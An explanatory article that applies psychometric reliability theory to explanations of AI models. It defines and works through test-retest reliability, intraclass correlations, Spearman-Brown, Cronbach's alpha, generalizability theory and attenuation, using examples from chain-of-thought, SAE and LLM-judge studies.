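# Psychometric reliability theory applied to AI explanation methods

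## What does it mean for an explanation of an AI model to be reliable?

Psychometrics is the theory of mental measurement. Psychologists developed it because a person who takes the same test twice rarely gets the same score. Each score reflects both something stable about the person and something specific to that sitting. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores, across the people tested, that would reappear if they took the test again. Explanations of AI models raise the same problem. Researchers and auditors treat the reasoning that a language model writes, or the output of a tool that inspects its internals, as information about the model. If a second run produces a different explanation, it is unclear how much they learned from the first.

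In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had four language models judge whether texts for a human-resources department obeyed instructions such as a limit of 200 words. Each judge returned a yes-or-no verdict with a short justification, and each judged the same texts in 90 runs at temperature 0, the setting at which a model always takes its most probable next word. The verdicts agreed in more than 99% of repeated runs, but the justifications for the word-count check varied. A judge might report 185 words in one run and 192 in another. Both counts support the verdict that the text is within the limit, but at most one of them can be right. When Shergadwala grouped the matching justifications, the largest group held on average only 19% of the runs for the 200-word check and 30% for a similar check on a second kind of text. Where the judges could quote their evidence from the text, as when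 they looked for skills from a given list, they gave the same reasons in more than 90% of runs.

*Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) gives a cruder count, based on three repetitions of each case with models from two families. All three decisions matched but the text of the reasons changed in 38 of 100 model-case pairs in one family and 22 of 100 in the other. This count includes harmless rewording, so it overstates how often the reasons themselves changed.

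### The kinds of explanation

A chain of thought is the reasoning text a language model writes before its answer. Models usually choose each word, or piece of a word, with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce many different chains. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) treat a chain as one sample from the distribution of chains the prompt can produce, and argue that one sample is not enough to establish what caused the answer.

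A self-explanation is a model's account of why it gave an answer, usually requested after the answer. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, use the term more broadly to include chains of thought. It helps to keep the two apart because a chain of thought can influence the answer, unlike an account requested afterwards. Herrewijnen and colleagues also doubt that self-explanations are introspective reports, since the model generates them by the same process as any other text, with no special access to how it reached its prediction.

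A saliency map explains a model's output without relying on the model's own words. It gives each part of an input, such as a pixel or a word, a number for its influence on the output. Laid over an image, the numbers look like a heat map. Many methods compute them from gradients, which measure how much the output would shift if each input changed very slightly. SHAP, a related method, uses a rule from game theory to divide credit among the inputs. Its results can depend on random steps, such as the choice of background data for comparison, and *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes how rerunning the same query with different random seeds can yield different explanations.

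A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, the numbers the model computes between input and output. If a weighted sum of activations can separate true statements from false ones, the information is present at that point in the network, but the model may not use it.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to represent a model's activations using a few active features out of many. Researchers hope that each feature stands for something a person can recognise, such as legal language or computer code, but the features are unlabelled. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) examines a procedure in which one language model writes a description of each feature and a second language model uses that description to predict where the feature will be active in new text. The autointerpretability score measures how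 good these predictions are.

A circuit is a set of components in a network, and the connections between them, that researchers claim carries out a particular task. They test the claim by switching components off, or by replacing their activations with those from another input, and recording the effect on the output.

### Classical test theory

Charles Spearman, a British psychologist, showed in 1904 that errors of measurement pull the observed correlation between two measures towards zero. Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick gave the theory that grew out of this its standard modern form in *Statistical Theories of Mental Test Scores* (1968). It starts from one equation:

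X = T + E

X is the observed score, T the true score and E the error. The equation looks like a bold assumption about the world, but most of it is definition. The textbook chapter *Classical Test Theory* defines the true score as the expected observed score over all hypothetical repetitions of the same measurement procedure. The error is whatever remains on one occasion, X − T, so errors average to zero by construction. True scores and errors are also uncorrelated in the model, which means that their variances across units (the things that receive scores) simply add:

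Var(X) = Var(T) + Var(E)

Reliability is the part of the total that comes from true scores:

reliability = Var(T) / Var(X)

At 1, every difference between units would reappear in a repetition. At 0, the differences are all chance.

For a person, the repetitions are imaginary, because people learn from earlier sittings and get tired. The chapter *Reliability*, from another psychometrics textbook, therefore asks readers to imagine rewinding time between measurements. With a language model, such repetition is nearly possible, because anyone can send the same prompt in a thousand new sessions, none of which carries a memory of the others. The conditions under which the model runs are harder to keep constant. Commercial providers often offer no control over the random seed, as *ReasonBENCH* (2025) points out, and reasoning varies from run to run even at temperature 0.

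The name "true score" is misleading because a true score (T) includes systematic error, which is a departure from the truth that repeats every time. The chapter *Reliability*, by Stanford's AIMS Lab, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. Its true score is two degrees above the actual temperature, so averaging a thousand readings gives a precise but wrong result. Because the two-degree error is part of T, it counts as signal in the reliability ratio.

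An explanation can also be reliable but wrong. Suppose a model that screens loan applications outputs low income as the reason for its decision on some applicants and a short credit history for others, always with the same reason for the same applicant. These reasons are perfectly reliable, but they are all wrong if the model decided every case by postcode.

The ratio also depends on which units are included. If the error variance is 4 and the true-score variance is 16, reliability is 0.8. With a more uniform set of units, whose true-score variance is 4, reliability drops to 0.5 even though the procedure is the same. Shergadwala's data contain an extreme example. On a check that most texts passed, repeated verdicts agreed 99.8% of the time, yet Fleiss' kappa, a coefficient that discounts the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.523. Shergadwala considers the low kappa a statistical artefact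 and prefers a coefficient that stays high in such cases. That is reasonable if the goal is to show that a verdict will repeat. But the low kappa is also informative, because a judge that says yes to nearly everything has had little chance to show that it can tell a compliant text from a faulty one.

### Reliability and its neighbours

Validity concerns what can be concluded from a score. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the extent to which a test measures what its designers meant it to measure. Evidence for validity has to come from outside the score. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), one model tried to predict how another would behave, with and without the other's self-explanation. For the best-performing models, the explanation corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. Rerunning the explanations could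 not have supplied that evidence. Reliability still matters to validity, because a score that changes at random between repetitions cannot correlate strongly with anything else, and reliability theory quantifies that limit.

Most readers of an explanation want faithfulness, the degree to which the explanation reports what actually produced the model's output. In psychometric terms, this is the validity of reading the explanation's reasons as the causes of the output. An explanation can be reliable without being faithful. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may repeatedly return the same ranking of reasons while its output depends more strongly on others. Plausibility, meaning how convincing an explanation looks to a person, is a separate property. *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026) sorts earlier evaluations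 under consistency, plausibility and faithfulness. Consistency in that paper is related to reliability but differs from it, because it means giving consistent explanations on similar examples, each of which is a new unit, whereas reliability concerns repeated measurements of the same unit.

Accuracy is a property of a single claim. The claim that the text has 192 words is either correct or incorrect, and so is the verdict. Shergadwala's judges could therefore give an accurate verdict even if their word count was inaccurate.

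Robustness is the hardest to separate from reliability, because the two are often measured with the same data. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) studies models that decide whether two records describe the same thing. It compares the explanations that different prompts elicit for one prediction, and counts agreement between them as robustness. The explanations often disagreed. The same comparison becomes a study of reliability if the researcher decides that the prompt's wording has no bearing on what the explanation is about. Wording is then a facet, a factor of the measurement design that can vary, and disagreement across wordings counts as error. But if the new wording changes the question, a different explanation may be desirable. Wang and colleagues hold that reliability is broader than "robustness" or "replicability" as computer scientists use those words,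 because it also covers inconsistency among test items, raters and datasets.

### Three kinds of reliability

Test-retest reliability is the consistency of scores when someone repeats a procedure on the same units. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026), six models applied written rules to Korean customer-support dialogues, three times each. The models' agreement with themselves, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.74 to 0.97.

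Inter-rater reliability is consistency when different people or models do the scoring. In the same experiment, judges from different providers agreed much less, with a mean kappa of 0.55 when the rules were in Korean and 0.71 when they were in English. Asking for a written rationale before the verdict raised these figures to 0.64 and 0.78. The models rated dialogues, not explanations, but the gap matters to anyone who uses a model to rate explanations. A judge can apply one standard consistently while other judges apply a different one, and rerunning that judge won't reveal the difference.

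Internal consistency is the degree to which several items or metrics meant to measure one thing vary together. On an internally consistent exam, students who do well on the odd-numbered questions also tend to do well on the even-numbered ones. For SAE features, the items can be the four metrics that van der Ben and colleagues use to measure how interpretable a feature is. They compared two SAE designs on a small language model, Pythia-160M, and the designs differed by 0.44 standard deviations on one metric, 0.10 on another and 0.01 on a third. These are differences between averages, so they are only slight evidence of weak internal consistency. A proper estimate needs all four scores for each feature.

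### Naming the unit, the score and the replicate

Test theory applies to numerical scores, and an explanation such as a heat map or a paragraph of reasoning is not itself a score. Its reliability is therefore undefined until someone specifies the unit being scored, the score it receives, and what counts as a replicate, meaning one repetition of the measurement.

The choice of score alone can change how reliable an explanation appears. Pawar and colleagues asked models for a decision and the three factors that most influenced it, then sent the same input again and counted how many of the three positions had changed. When the models recommended financial advisors, 93% of positions changed if they named the factors in their own words, compared with 24% if they had to choose from a fixed list of names. Much of the apparent instability came from paraphrasing, though a good part remained with the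 fixed list.

Macar and colleagues ran an experiment in which they asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, whether to invite job candidates to an interview. On eight prompts the answer varied from run to run, with yes in 46% of runs on average, and chains of thought that called the candidate overqualified tended to end in no. We can apply reliability theory here by treating the prompt as the unit, whether the chain calls the candidate overqualified as the score, and each newly sampled chain as a replicate. Reliability is then high if the remark appears nearly every time for some prompts and almost never for others, and low if it appears about half the time for every prompt.

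Reliability can also be measured with one finished chain of thought as the unit and a second reading of it as the replicate. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses this design. A judge model labelled the reasoning in 200 outputs for false premises and for whether the conclusion followed, then labelled the same 200 again. A judge could repeat every label perfectly even if the chains generated for the same prompt contradicted each other. Comparing those chains with each other also concerns "the reliability of chain of thought", but figures from the two designs are not interchangeable.

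In the SAE case, the unit is a feature. The score can be what van der Ben and colleagues call simulation, the correlation between the activations a model predicts from the feature's description and the actual activations. The replicate can be one of several things, including a paraphrase of the description or a fresh random draw of example texts. On Pythia-160M, the intraclass correlation, a reliability coefficient that divides the variance between features by the total variance, was 0.86 across paraphrases. It was −0.02 across draws of example texts, so the differences in score between features on one draw did not predict the differences on the next.

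## How is a reliability coefficient calculated for explanations?

A reliability coefficient is calculated from a table of scores, with a row for each unit and a column for each replicate. Every way of scoring an explanation discards some of the information in it.

### Turning an explanation into a number

The simplest score is 1 if an explanation mentions a given factor and 0 if it does not. This score omits how much weight the factor received and whether it counted for or against the decision. It can also be noisy, even when the model behaves very differently on different prompts. Suppose a model's chain of thought calls a job candidate overqualified in 90% of runs on half the prompts and in 10% of runs on the other half. The Stanford chapter *Reliability* gives the error variance of such a score as p(1 − p), where p is the probability of scoring 1. That is 0.09 on every prompt. The true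 scores are 0.9 and 0.1, with a variance of 0.16, so the reliability of a single run is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.09) = 0.64.

Researchers can also compare all the features that two explanations cite. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026), which evaluates explanations of image classifications, proposes grading reproducibility by the overlap between the features cited in repeated runs, from "not reproducible" at 0% to "perfectly reproducible" at 100%. It leaves the measurement to future work. Overlap does not account for the order of the features. The method also compares an explanation only with other explanations of the same input, so a model that cited the same three features for every image would get the top grade.

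A ranking keeps the order of the factors but discards the distances between them, and a top-three list omits every factor below third place. To compare such lists, van der Ben and colleagues use the Jaccard index, the number of entries two lists share divided by the number of distinct entries across both. Two top-three lists with two factors in common score 2/4 = 0.5. Some overlap would occur by chance, so they divide this score by the value expected from random selection, k / (2N − k) for lists of k entries from a pool of N. If the model chooses from ten factors, the expected value is 3/17, or 0.18, so a score of 0.5 is 2.8 times chance.

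Saliency maps and SHAP values are already numerical, but the reliability coefficient still depends on which units are scored. If the units are loan applications and the score is the SHAP value of income, reliability is high when income consistently matters more for some applications than for others. If the units are the pixels of one image, a blank background that always scores near zero can raise the coefficient, because it adds differences between units that any method would reproduce. Maps are often rescaled to the same range before comparison, which removes information about how strong the influence was overall.

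Measuring text similarity doesn't require a list of factors. A language model turns each explanation into a vector, and the angle between two vectors measures how alike the texts are. This measure can miss important differences. For example, two of Shergadwala's justifications that reported 185 and 192 words would look almost identical. In the experiments by van der Ben and colleagues, descriptions of the same SAE feature remained similar across conditions even when the feature's interpretability score changed substantially. Similarity also describes a pair of texts, so a single explanation has no score to put in the table. We can roughly approximate reliability by comparing the similarity between reruns of one prompt with the similarity between different prompts. An average of 0.90 between reruns is weak evidence of reliability if explanations of unrelated prompts reach 0.88.

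The rest of the calculation assumes numerical scores. For unordered labels, researchers usually turn to agreement coefficients such as Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha.

### The one-way intraclass correlation

Suppose a researcher asks a model to explain its decisions on four loan applications, reruns each prompt three times, and counts how many sentences in each explanation are about the applicant's income.

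| Prompt | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The intraclass correlation (ICC) estimates the reliability ratio, Var(T) / Var(X), from two mean squares computed from this table. The mean square within units, MSW, is the average of the row variances. The four rows have variances of 1, 1, 1 and 0, so MSW is 0.75. The mean square between units, MSB, is the variance of the row means multiplied by the number of replicates, k. The means 8, 5, 3 and 6 have a variance of 4.33, so MSB is 3 × 4.33 = 13.

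Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, set out how these two numbers lead to a reliability. Scores in one row share a true score, so they differ only by error, and MSW estimates Var(E). The row means differ for two reasons: the true scores differ, and some error survives the averaging. Averaging k replicates divides the error variance by k, so the variance of the row means is about Var(T) + Var(E)/k. Multiplying by k gives the expected value of MSB:

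MSB ≈ k·Var(T) + Var(E)

MSW ≈ Var(E)

Solving for the true-score variance gives Var(T) ≈ (MSB − MSW)/k, which is 12.25/3 = 4.08 in the example. Putting both estimates into the reliability ratio gives the one-way ICC for a single replicate:

ICC(1,1) = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (k − 1)·MSW)

Here it is 12.25/14.5 = 0.84. The first 1 in the name stands for the one-way model, which takes no account of columns, and the second for the number of replicates behind each score. If the researcher reports the mean of all k runs, the error variance in the ratio shrinks to Var(E)/k, and the formula becomes:

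ICC(1,k) = (MSB − MSW) / MSB

For the mean of three runs, ICC(1,3) = 12.25/13 = 0.94.

### The population of units

If we keep only prompts B and D, MSB falls to 1.5 and MSW to 0.5, and ICC(1,1) drops to 1/2.5 = 0.40. The reruns are no noisier than before, but the remaining prompts are much alike, so the estimate of Var(T) falls from 4.08 to 0.33. Psychometricians call this restriction of range. Two prompts are too few for a trustworthy ICC, but a thousand similar prompts would also lower it. Reliability is therefore a property of a measure in a particular population of units. A coefficient from a varied set of loan applications doesn't carry over to a set of borderline cases, which may be the ones an auditor cares about.

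In *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring*, the single-rating ICC on test data ranged from 0.24 to 0.77 across essay topics, though this may partly reflect differences in how consistently people rate each topic. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) calculated ICCs for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps), with queries as the units. On the GAIA benchmark, the values ranged from 0.304 to 0.774 across models. They interpret the variance between queries as task difficulty and the variance within a query as the agent's inconsistency. On that reading, a high ICC means that the same queries stay easy or hard from run to run, and using queries of equal difficulty would lower the ICC however consistent the agent was.

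A low ICC can even be the main finding. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, corrupted the input to nine models that convert sentences into vectors and measured how much of its performance each model kept. Differences between models accounted for 14% of the variance in the response to word deletion (an ICC of 0.14) and 60% for character replacement. The first figure is low because the models responded nearly alike to missing words, with average curves only about 2% apart, so it is not a sign of careless measurement.

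Experimental psychologists know a version of this as the reliability paradox, after a paper of that name by Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017). In the Stroop task, people take longer to name the colour of the ink when the printed word names a different colour. The effect appears in almost any sample, yet as *Reliability and statistical power* notes, the size of a person's effect often correlates poorly between two sittings. *Test-retest reliability for common tasks in vision science* describes a proposed cause. Tasks became popular because they produced a similar effect in everyone, which leaves few differences between people for a correlation to detect. The same could happen with explanations. An experimenter could use a score to establish that a hint planted in the prompt changes what models write on average, even though the same score is useless for finding the prompts where it changes most.

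In the extreme case, a model gives the same explanation for every input. Every cell in the table is then 6, and agreement between runs is 100%. Both mean squares are zero, so the ICC is 0/0, which is undefined. No other formula would solve this, because the data contain no differences between units that could be reproduced across runs. The researcher can report the agreement and the absence of variation, but not a reliability coefficient.

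Reliability can also be high when agreement is poor. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) had models mark exam answers five times on 291 criteria. InternVL3 had an ICC of 0.874 but gave the same mark in all five runs on only 49.8% of the criteria. Its marks typically varied by about a quarter of a mark between runs, which was small compared with the differences between answers. Pixtral had a higher ICC than Qwen2.5-VL (0.862 against 0.790) but gave the same mark in all runs on fewer criteria (36.4% against 41.9%). Which of these two was more consistent depends on whether the user needs the same mark each time or only a stable ordering of the answers.

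### Averaging over replicates

Charles Spearman and William Brown each published, in 1910, a formula for how reliability grows when a score averages more replicates. If one replicate has reliability ρ, the mean of K replicates has:

ρ(K) = Kρ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

For the loan example, the formula gives a reliability of 0.94 for the mean of three runs, up from 0.84 for a single run, which matches the result from the mean squares. The formula can also give the number of runs needed to reach a target reliability. For prompts B and D alone, where a single run has a reliability of 0.40, a researcher who wants 0.80 needs the mean of six runs. The formula assumes that the new replicates are as good as the old ones and that their errors are independent. If one lenient judge scores all six explanations, the errors are not independent, and averaging does not remove the leniency.

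The same ratings can look reliable or unreliable depending on whether a source reports the coefficient for a single rating or for an average of several. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) reports ratings of simulated counselling sessions by a panel of 15 experts. The reliability was 0.20 for one expert and 0.79 for a 15-expert average, as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. But the paper cautions that only eight to ten experts rated each session, and by the same formula, averages of that many ratings have a reliability of roughly 0.67 to 0.71. GPT-5.5, one of the language models in the comparison, had a reliability of 0.85 for a single run and 0.94 for the mean of three. The model's figures compare runs of the same model, whereas the experts' figures compare different people, so the model's higher reliability is no evidence that it is the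 better rater.

The formula can also be used to check published figures. *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States* (2026) reports single-run values of 0.93 to 0.99 for several scores that language models assigned to users, and values above 0.999 for the mean of four runs. By the formula, averaging four runs should raise 0.93 to 0.98 and 0.99 to 0.998. If both sets of figures describe the same scores, averaging cannot explain the values above 0.999. The single-run value is the relevant one when a system acts on one run, as the paper says, and also when an auditor will see one explanation per decision.

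### When one replicate shifts every score

In the loan table, run 1 of prompt A does not correspond to run 1 of prompt B, so shuffling the scores in a row across its columns would change nothing. The one-way ICC is intended for this situation. *Establishing reliable neural health measures in adult cochlear implant users* used ICC(1,1) for the same reason, because each patient had a separate schedule and one patient's first session did not correspond to another's.

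Each column has a specific meaning when the columns represent three wordings of the request or three judges. Suppose they represent wordings, and the third includes a request for more detail, which adds three sentences about income to every explanation. The third column becomes 12, 7, 7 and 9. The prompts rank in nearly the same order under each wording, but ICC(1,1) falls from 0.84 to 0.39 because the shift counts as ordinary error in the one-way model.

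A two-way model separates the shift from the error. It needs the mean square between columns, MSC, calculated from the column means as MSB is from the row means, and the residual mean square, MSE, which covers what is left once the row and column means are taken out. In the altered table MSB is still 13, MSC is 15.25 and MSE is 0.92. Two coefficients follow, with n as the number of units:

ICC(3,1) = (MSB − MSE) / (MSB + (k − 1)·MSE)

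ICC(2,1) = (MSB − MSE) / (MSB + (k − 1)·MSE + k·(MSC − MSE)/n)

ICC(3,1) measures consistency, meaning how well the units keep their order and their distances from one column to the next. It excludes the shift and equals 0.81. ICC(2,1) measures absolute agreement. The last term in its denominator adds the variance of the shift to the error, which lowers the coefficient to 0.47. A researcher who wants to know which applications lead the model to write more about income needs only consistency. An auditor who flags every explanation with more than six sentences about income needs absolute agreement, because the shift moves some explanations past that threshold.

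Statisticians have traditionally used ICC(2,1) when raters are drawn at random from a larger pool and ICC(3,1) when the raters are the only ones of interest. Liljequist and colleagues argue that this distinction makes no difference to the calculation in a reliability study, and that researchers should compute all three single-score coefficients. If the coefficients nearly agree, as they do in the original loan table (0.84, 0.84 and 0.81), there is little sign of a shift. If consistency is clearly higher than agreement, there is probably a shift, and ICC(1,1) is misleading.

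Van der Ben and colleagues treat their corpora, explainer models and paraphrases as fixed conditions in a "two-way mixed" model. Older usage would pair that model with ICC(3,1), but they call their coefficient ICC(2,1). According to the analysis by Liljequist and colleagues, this mismatch is harmless as long as the software computed absolute agreement. If a paper reports only "the ICC", readers can't tell whether a systematic shift between conditions would have lowered it.

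### Negative estimates

A variance cannot be negative, so neither can a true reliability. The estimate can be negative because it subtracts MSW from MSB, and MSB can be the smaller of the two by chance. Liljequist and colleagues call a negative ICC(1,1) "simply a bad (unfortunate) estimate", most likely in small samples. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) used two training runs to measure how hard images are for a classifier to learn, and obtained values as low as −0.06. When the true reliability is zero, roughly half of all estimates should fall below zero. A negative estimate is best read as a sign that the study detected no stable differences between units.

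A negative value whose confidence interval excludes zero needs another explanation. On Apertus-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model, van der Ben and colleagues report an ICC of −0.08 for one interpretability metric across random draws of example texts, with an interval from −0.11 to −0.05. They interpret negative values as rankings less consistent than chance. Another possibility is that each draw shifts the scores of all features together. The numerator of ICC(1,1) then estimates Var(T) minus 1/k times the variance of the shift, which is negative when the features hardly differ. Average scores were stable across most of their conditions, which counts against this explanation. Computing ICC(3,1) on the same scores would help settle the question, since a common shift doesn't affect that coefficient.

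### Cronbach's alpha

The columns can also be items, such as six metrics that are all supposed to measure the quality of an explanation. Cronbach's alpha is the usual coefficient of internal consistency for the total of M items:

α = M/(M − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total)

If the items are uncorrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is zero. The more the items vary together, the larger the variance of the total and the higher the alpha. Alpha has the same value as ICC(3,k), the consistency of an average, with items in place of replicates.

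A high alpha does not prove that the items measure a single thing, though researchers often treat it as proof. Suppose three of the six metrics measure fluency and three measure faithfulness. Each has a variance of 1, metrics within a group correlate at 0.8, and the groups do not correlate at all. The item variances sum to 6. The total has a variance of 6 plus twice the sum of the six covariances of 0.8, which is 15.6. Alpha is then 1.2 × (1 − 6/15.6) = 0.74, a respectable figure even though the total mixes two unrelated properties. Adding more metrics to each group would raise it further. *Reliability* recommends checking the number of dimensions separately, for instance by factor analysis, and adds that a test with an alpha of 0.95 might be consistently measuring something its designers never intended. A low alpha does not prove that the metrics are imprecise, since six precise metrics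 of six different properties would also produce one.

### Several facets at once

An ICC handles one source of error at a time, but an explanation's score can vary with the wording of the request, the random seed and the judge. Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed generalizability theory for measurements with several sources of error and published the full account in 1972. The theory divides the variance of the scores into components for the units, each source of error (called a facet) and each interaction. An interaction between prompt and wording means that a new wording raises the score on some prompts and lowers it on others.

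Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023), in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, apply this to the evaluation of trained models, with test sentences as the units and training settings as a facet. Their reliability coefficient is the variance between sentences divided by the total, with every facet and interaction in the denominator. It therefore measures absolute agreement. The version in *Reliability* measures consistency and keeps only the interactions that involve the unit. For prompts scored under n(w) wordings by n(j) judges, its error variance is:

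error = Var(prompt × wording)/n(w) + Var(prompt × judge)/n(j) + Var(rest)/(n(w)·n(j))

Once a first study has estimated the components, a decision study puts them into this formula with different numbers of wordings and judges, and so predicts the reliability of a design before anyone pays for it. Take invented components of 4 for prompts, 3 for prompt × wording, 0.5 for prompt × judge and 2.5 for the rest:

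| Wordings | Judges | Error variance | Predicted reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6.0 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 10 | 3.3 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.1 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.05 | 0.79 |

The last three designs all produce ten scores per prompt. Using more judges to get those scores raises reliability only slightly, and with a single wording, even an unlimited number of judges could not raise it above 4/7, or 0.57. The first study needs several runs of each prompt under each wording, because a single run cannot separate the effect of the wording from random variation between runs.

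The calculation treats wording as a random facet, so the wordings used represent many others and the claim is about the average over all of them. A facet is fixed when the claim is limited to the level used, as in "explanations requested with this exact wording". With the wording fixed, the interaction between prompt and wording no longer counts as error, because it repeats whenever someone uses that wording. For one wording and one judge, the same components then give (4 + 3)/10 = 0.70 instead of 0.40. The higher figure supports a narrower claim, but a researcher who chose between the two after seeing both could present the higher one as an improvement, even though the data are the same.

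Li and Ni therefore decide before the analysis whether to average over a facet. They average if the reported result does not name the facet's level and any level could replace any other, and they report each level separately if the result names it. When in doubt, they keep the levels separate, because averaging can hide a reversal. On ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points when the prompt contained no solved examples and trailed it by 16.6 points when the prompt contained two. Averaging the two settings put Qwen ahead by 6.4 points.

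For SAE features, the disputed facet is the collection of texts on which researchers score them. As van der Ben and colleagues point out, a feature that scores well on general web text and badly on Wikipedia may be specialised, and a claim that names the collection can treat the difference as real. Specialisation is a weaker explanation for differences between the Pile and C4, which are both collections of general web text. The ten features that scored highest on one by the simulation metric overlapped with the top ten on the other at only 0.68 times the rate expected by chance.

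## Why does low reliability limit what an explanation can show?

Researchers and auditors usually use an explanation score as evidence about something else, such as how strongly a factor influenced the model's decision. Random error in the score weakens its correlation with that quantity, and the score's reliability determines by how much.

### The attenuation formula

Take loan applications as the units again. Let X be the number of sentences about income in the explanation of each decision. Let Y be a causal measure of income's influence: a researcher replaces the activations that carry the applicant's income with those from another application, and records how far the model's output moves. Both scores contain error:

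X = T(X) + E(X)

Y = T(Y) + E(Y)

The covariance of X and Y measures how far they rise and fall together. Because each score is a sum of two parts, their covariance is a sum of four:

Cov(X, Y) = Cov(T(X), T(Y)) + Cov(T(X), E(Y)) + Cov(E(X), T(Y)) + Cov(E(X), E(Y))

If the errors are independent of each other and of the true scores, the last three terms are zero. Noise then leaves the covariance unchanged, but it increases the spread of both scores. Since reliability is Var(T)/Var(X), the standard deviation of X equals that of T(X) divided by the square root of X's reliability, and the same holds for Y. A correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, which gives:

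observed correlation = true-score correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

Random measurement error makes the observed correlation between two measures, X and Y, weaker than the correlation between their true scores. Psychometricians call this attenuation. Because the true-score correlation is at most 1, the observed correlation is at most √(reliability of X × reliability of Y), the reliability ceiling for the pair. When Y is a criterion that stands for what X should measure, the observed correlation is called a validity coefficient. It cannot exceed the square root of X's reliability, and measurement error in Y lowers the ceiling further.

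Suppose, as an invented example, that the explanation score has a reliability of 0.35, the causal measure has a reliability of 0.60, and their true scores correlate at 0.80. The ceiling on the observed correlation is √(0.35 × 0.60) = 0.46, and the observed correlation is 0.80 × 0.46 = 0.37. The table also shows the case of a perfect criterion and the effect of averaging five explanations per application, which raises the reliability of the score to 0.73 by the Spearman–Brown formula.

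| Explanation score | Criterion | Ceiling | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One explanation | Reliability 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| One explanation | Perfect | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Mean of five | Reliability 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Mean of five | Perfect | 0.85 | 0.68 |

A researcher who observed a correlation of 0.37 might conclude that the explanations have little to do with the decisions. The explanation score would account for 13% of the variance in the causal measure, even though the true scores share 64%. The researcher would also need about 56 applications to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.37, compared with about 10 for 0.80. The attenuation formula also applies when X and Y come from two explanation methods, so some of the disagreement between methods may be noise.

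### Ceilings for real scores

A score with a reliability of 0.35 can still correlate at up to 0.59 with a criterion, but a reliability near zero allows only a weak correlation. The simulation score for SAE features had an intraclass correlation of −0.02 across random draws of example texts. Even if its true reliability were 0.05, its correlation with a criterion could not exceed 0.22, so we could learn little from one draw's score about any property of the feature that stays the same across draws.

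The criterion can be the less reliable of the two measures. Li and Ni recorded which of 2,365 science questions each of 15 language models answered correctly under 32 versions of the prompt. For every model, the reliability of a question's difficulty under a single version was at most 0.65. Predictions from a theory of why some questions are hard for a model therefore cannot correlate above 0.81 with difficulty measured under one prompt. Mean difficulty over all 32 versions had a reliability of at least 0.85 for every model that scored above chance, which raises the maximum correlation to at least 0.92.

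When the criterion is a human judgement, the ceiling can be higher than the agreement between two people. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) derives the ceiling for programs that predict human grades. A program that produced the true score for every essay would correlate with the human grades at the square root of their reliability. Two equally noisy raters correlate with each other at the reliability itself, because both sets of ratings contain error. If their ratings correlate at 0.50, a perfect program could correlate with either rater at 0.71. The paper obtains the same square-root ceiling for quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large differences more than small ones. A model that grades explanations is therefore not necessarily suspect if it agrees with people more than they agree with each other.

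Ratings of spoken English can be used to check the formula. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 raters judged fluency. Reliability was 0.371 for one rater and 0.979 for the average of all 80. If one rater and the average share the same true scores, the formula predicts a correlation of √(0.371 × 0.979) = 0.60 between them. The measured correlation was 0.62.

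The formula must use the reliability of the same score that is used in the correlation. If that score is the mean of three runs, the formula must use the reliability of a three-run mean. If the model explained every application under the same wording, a constant shift from that wording would not affect the correlation, so the consistency coefficient, ICC(3,1), gives the correct ceiling. In the loan table with the shifted column, ICC(3,1) was 0.81. Using ICC(1,1), which was 0.39, would make the ceiling too low.

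### Limits of the bound

The bound concerns correlations across units, so when reliability is low, we cannot use differences between explanations to learn about differences between the applications. An individual explanation may still be true, because even if a model gives different reasons for the same decision in different runs, the reason a particular applicant receives may be the right one.

The bound also doesn't apply to a comparison of averages. Suppose a researcher adds a hint to 400 prompts, leaves it out of another 400, and compares how often the explanations mention the hinted answer. The standard error of the difference is about 0.07 standard deviations, however low the reliability. Noise makes the standard deviation larger, but using more prompts can compensate. This is why researchers can still detect an average effect with a score subject to the reliability paradox.

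The assumption of independent errors is easier to violate. If the errors correlate, a second term appears in the formula:

observed correlation = true-score correlation × √(ρ(X) × ρ(Y)) + error correlation × √((1 − ρ(X)) × (1 − ρ(Y)))

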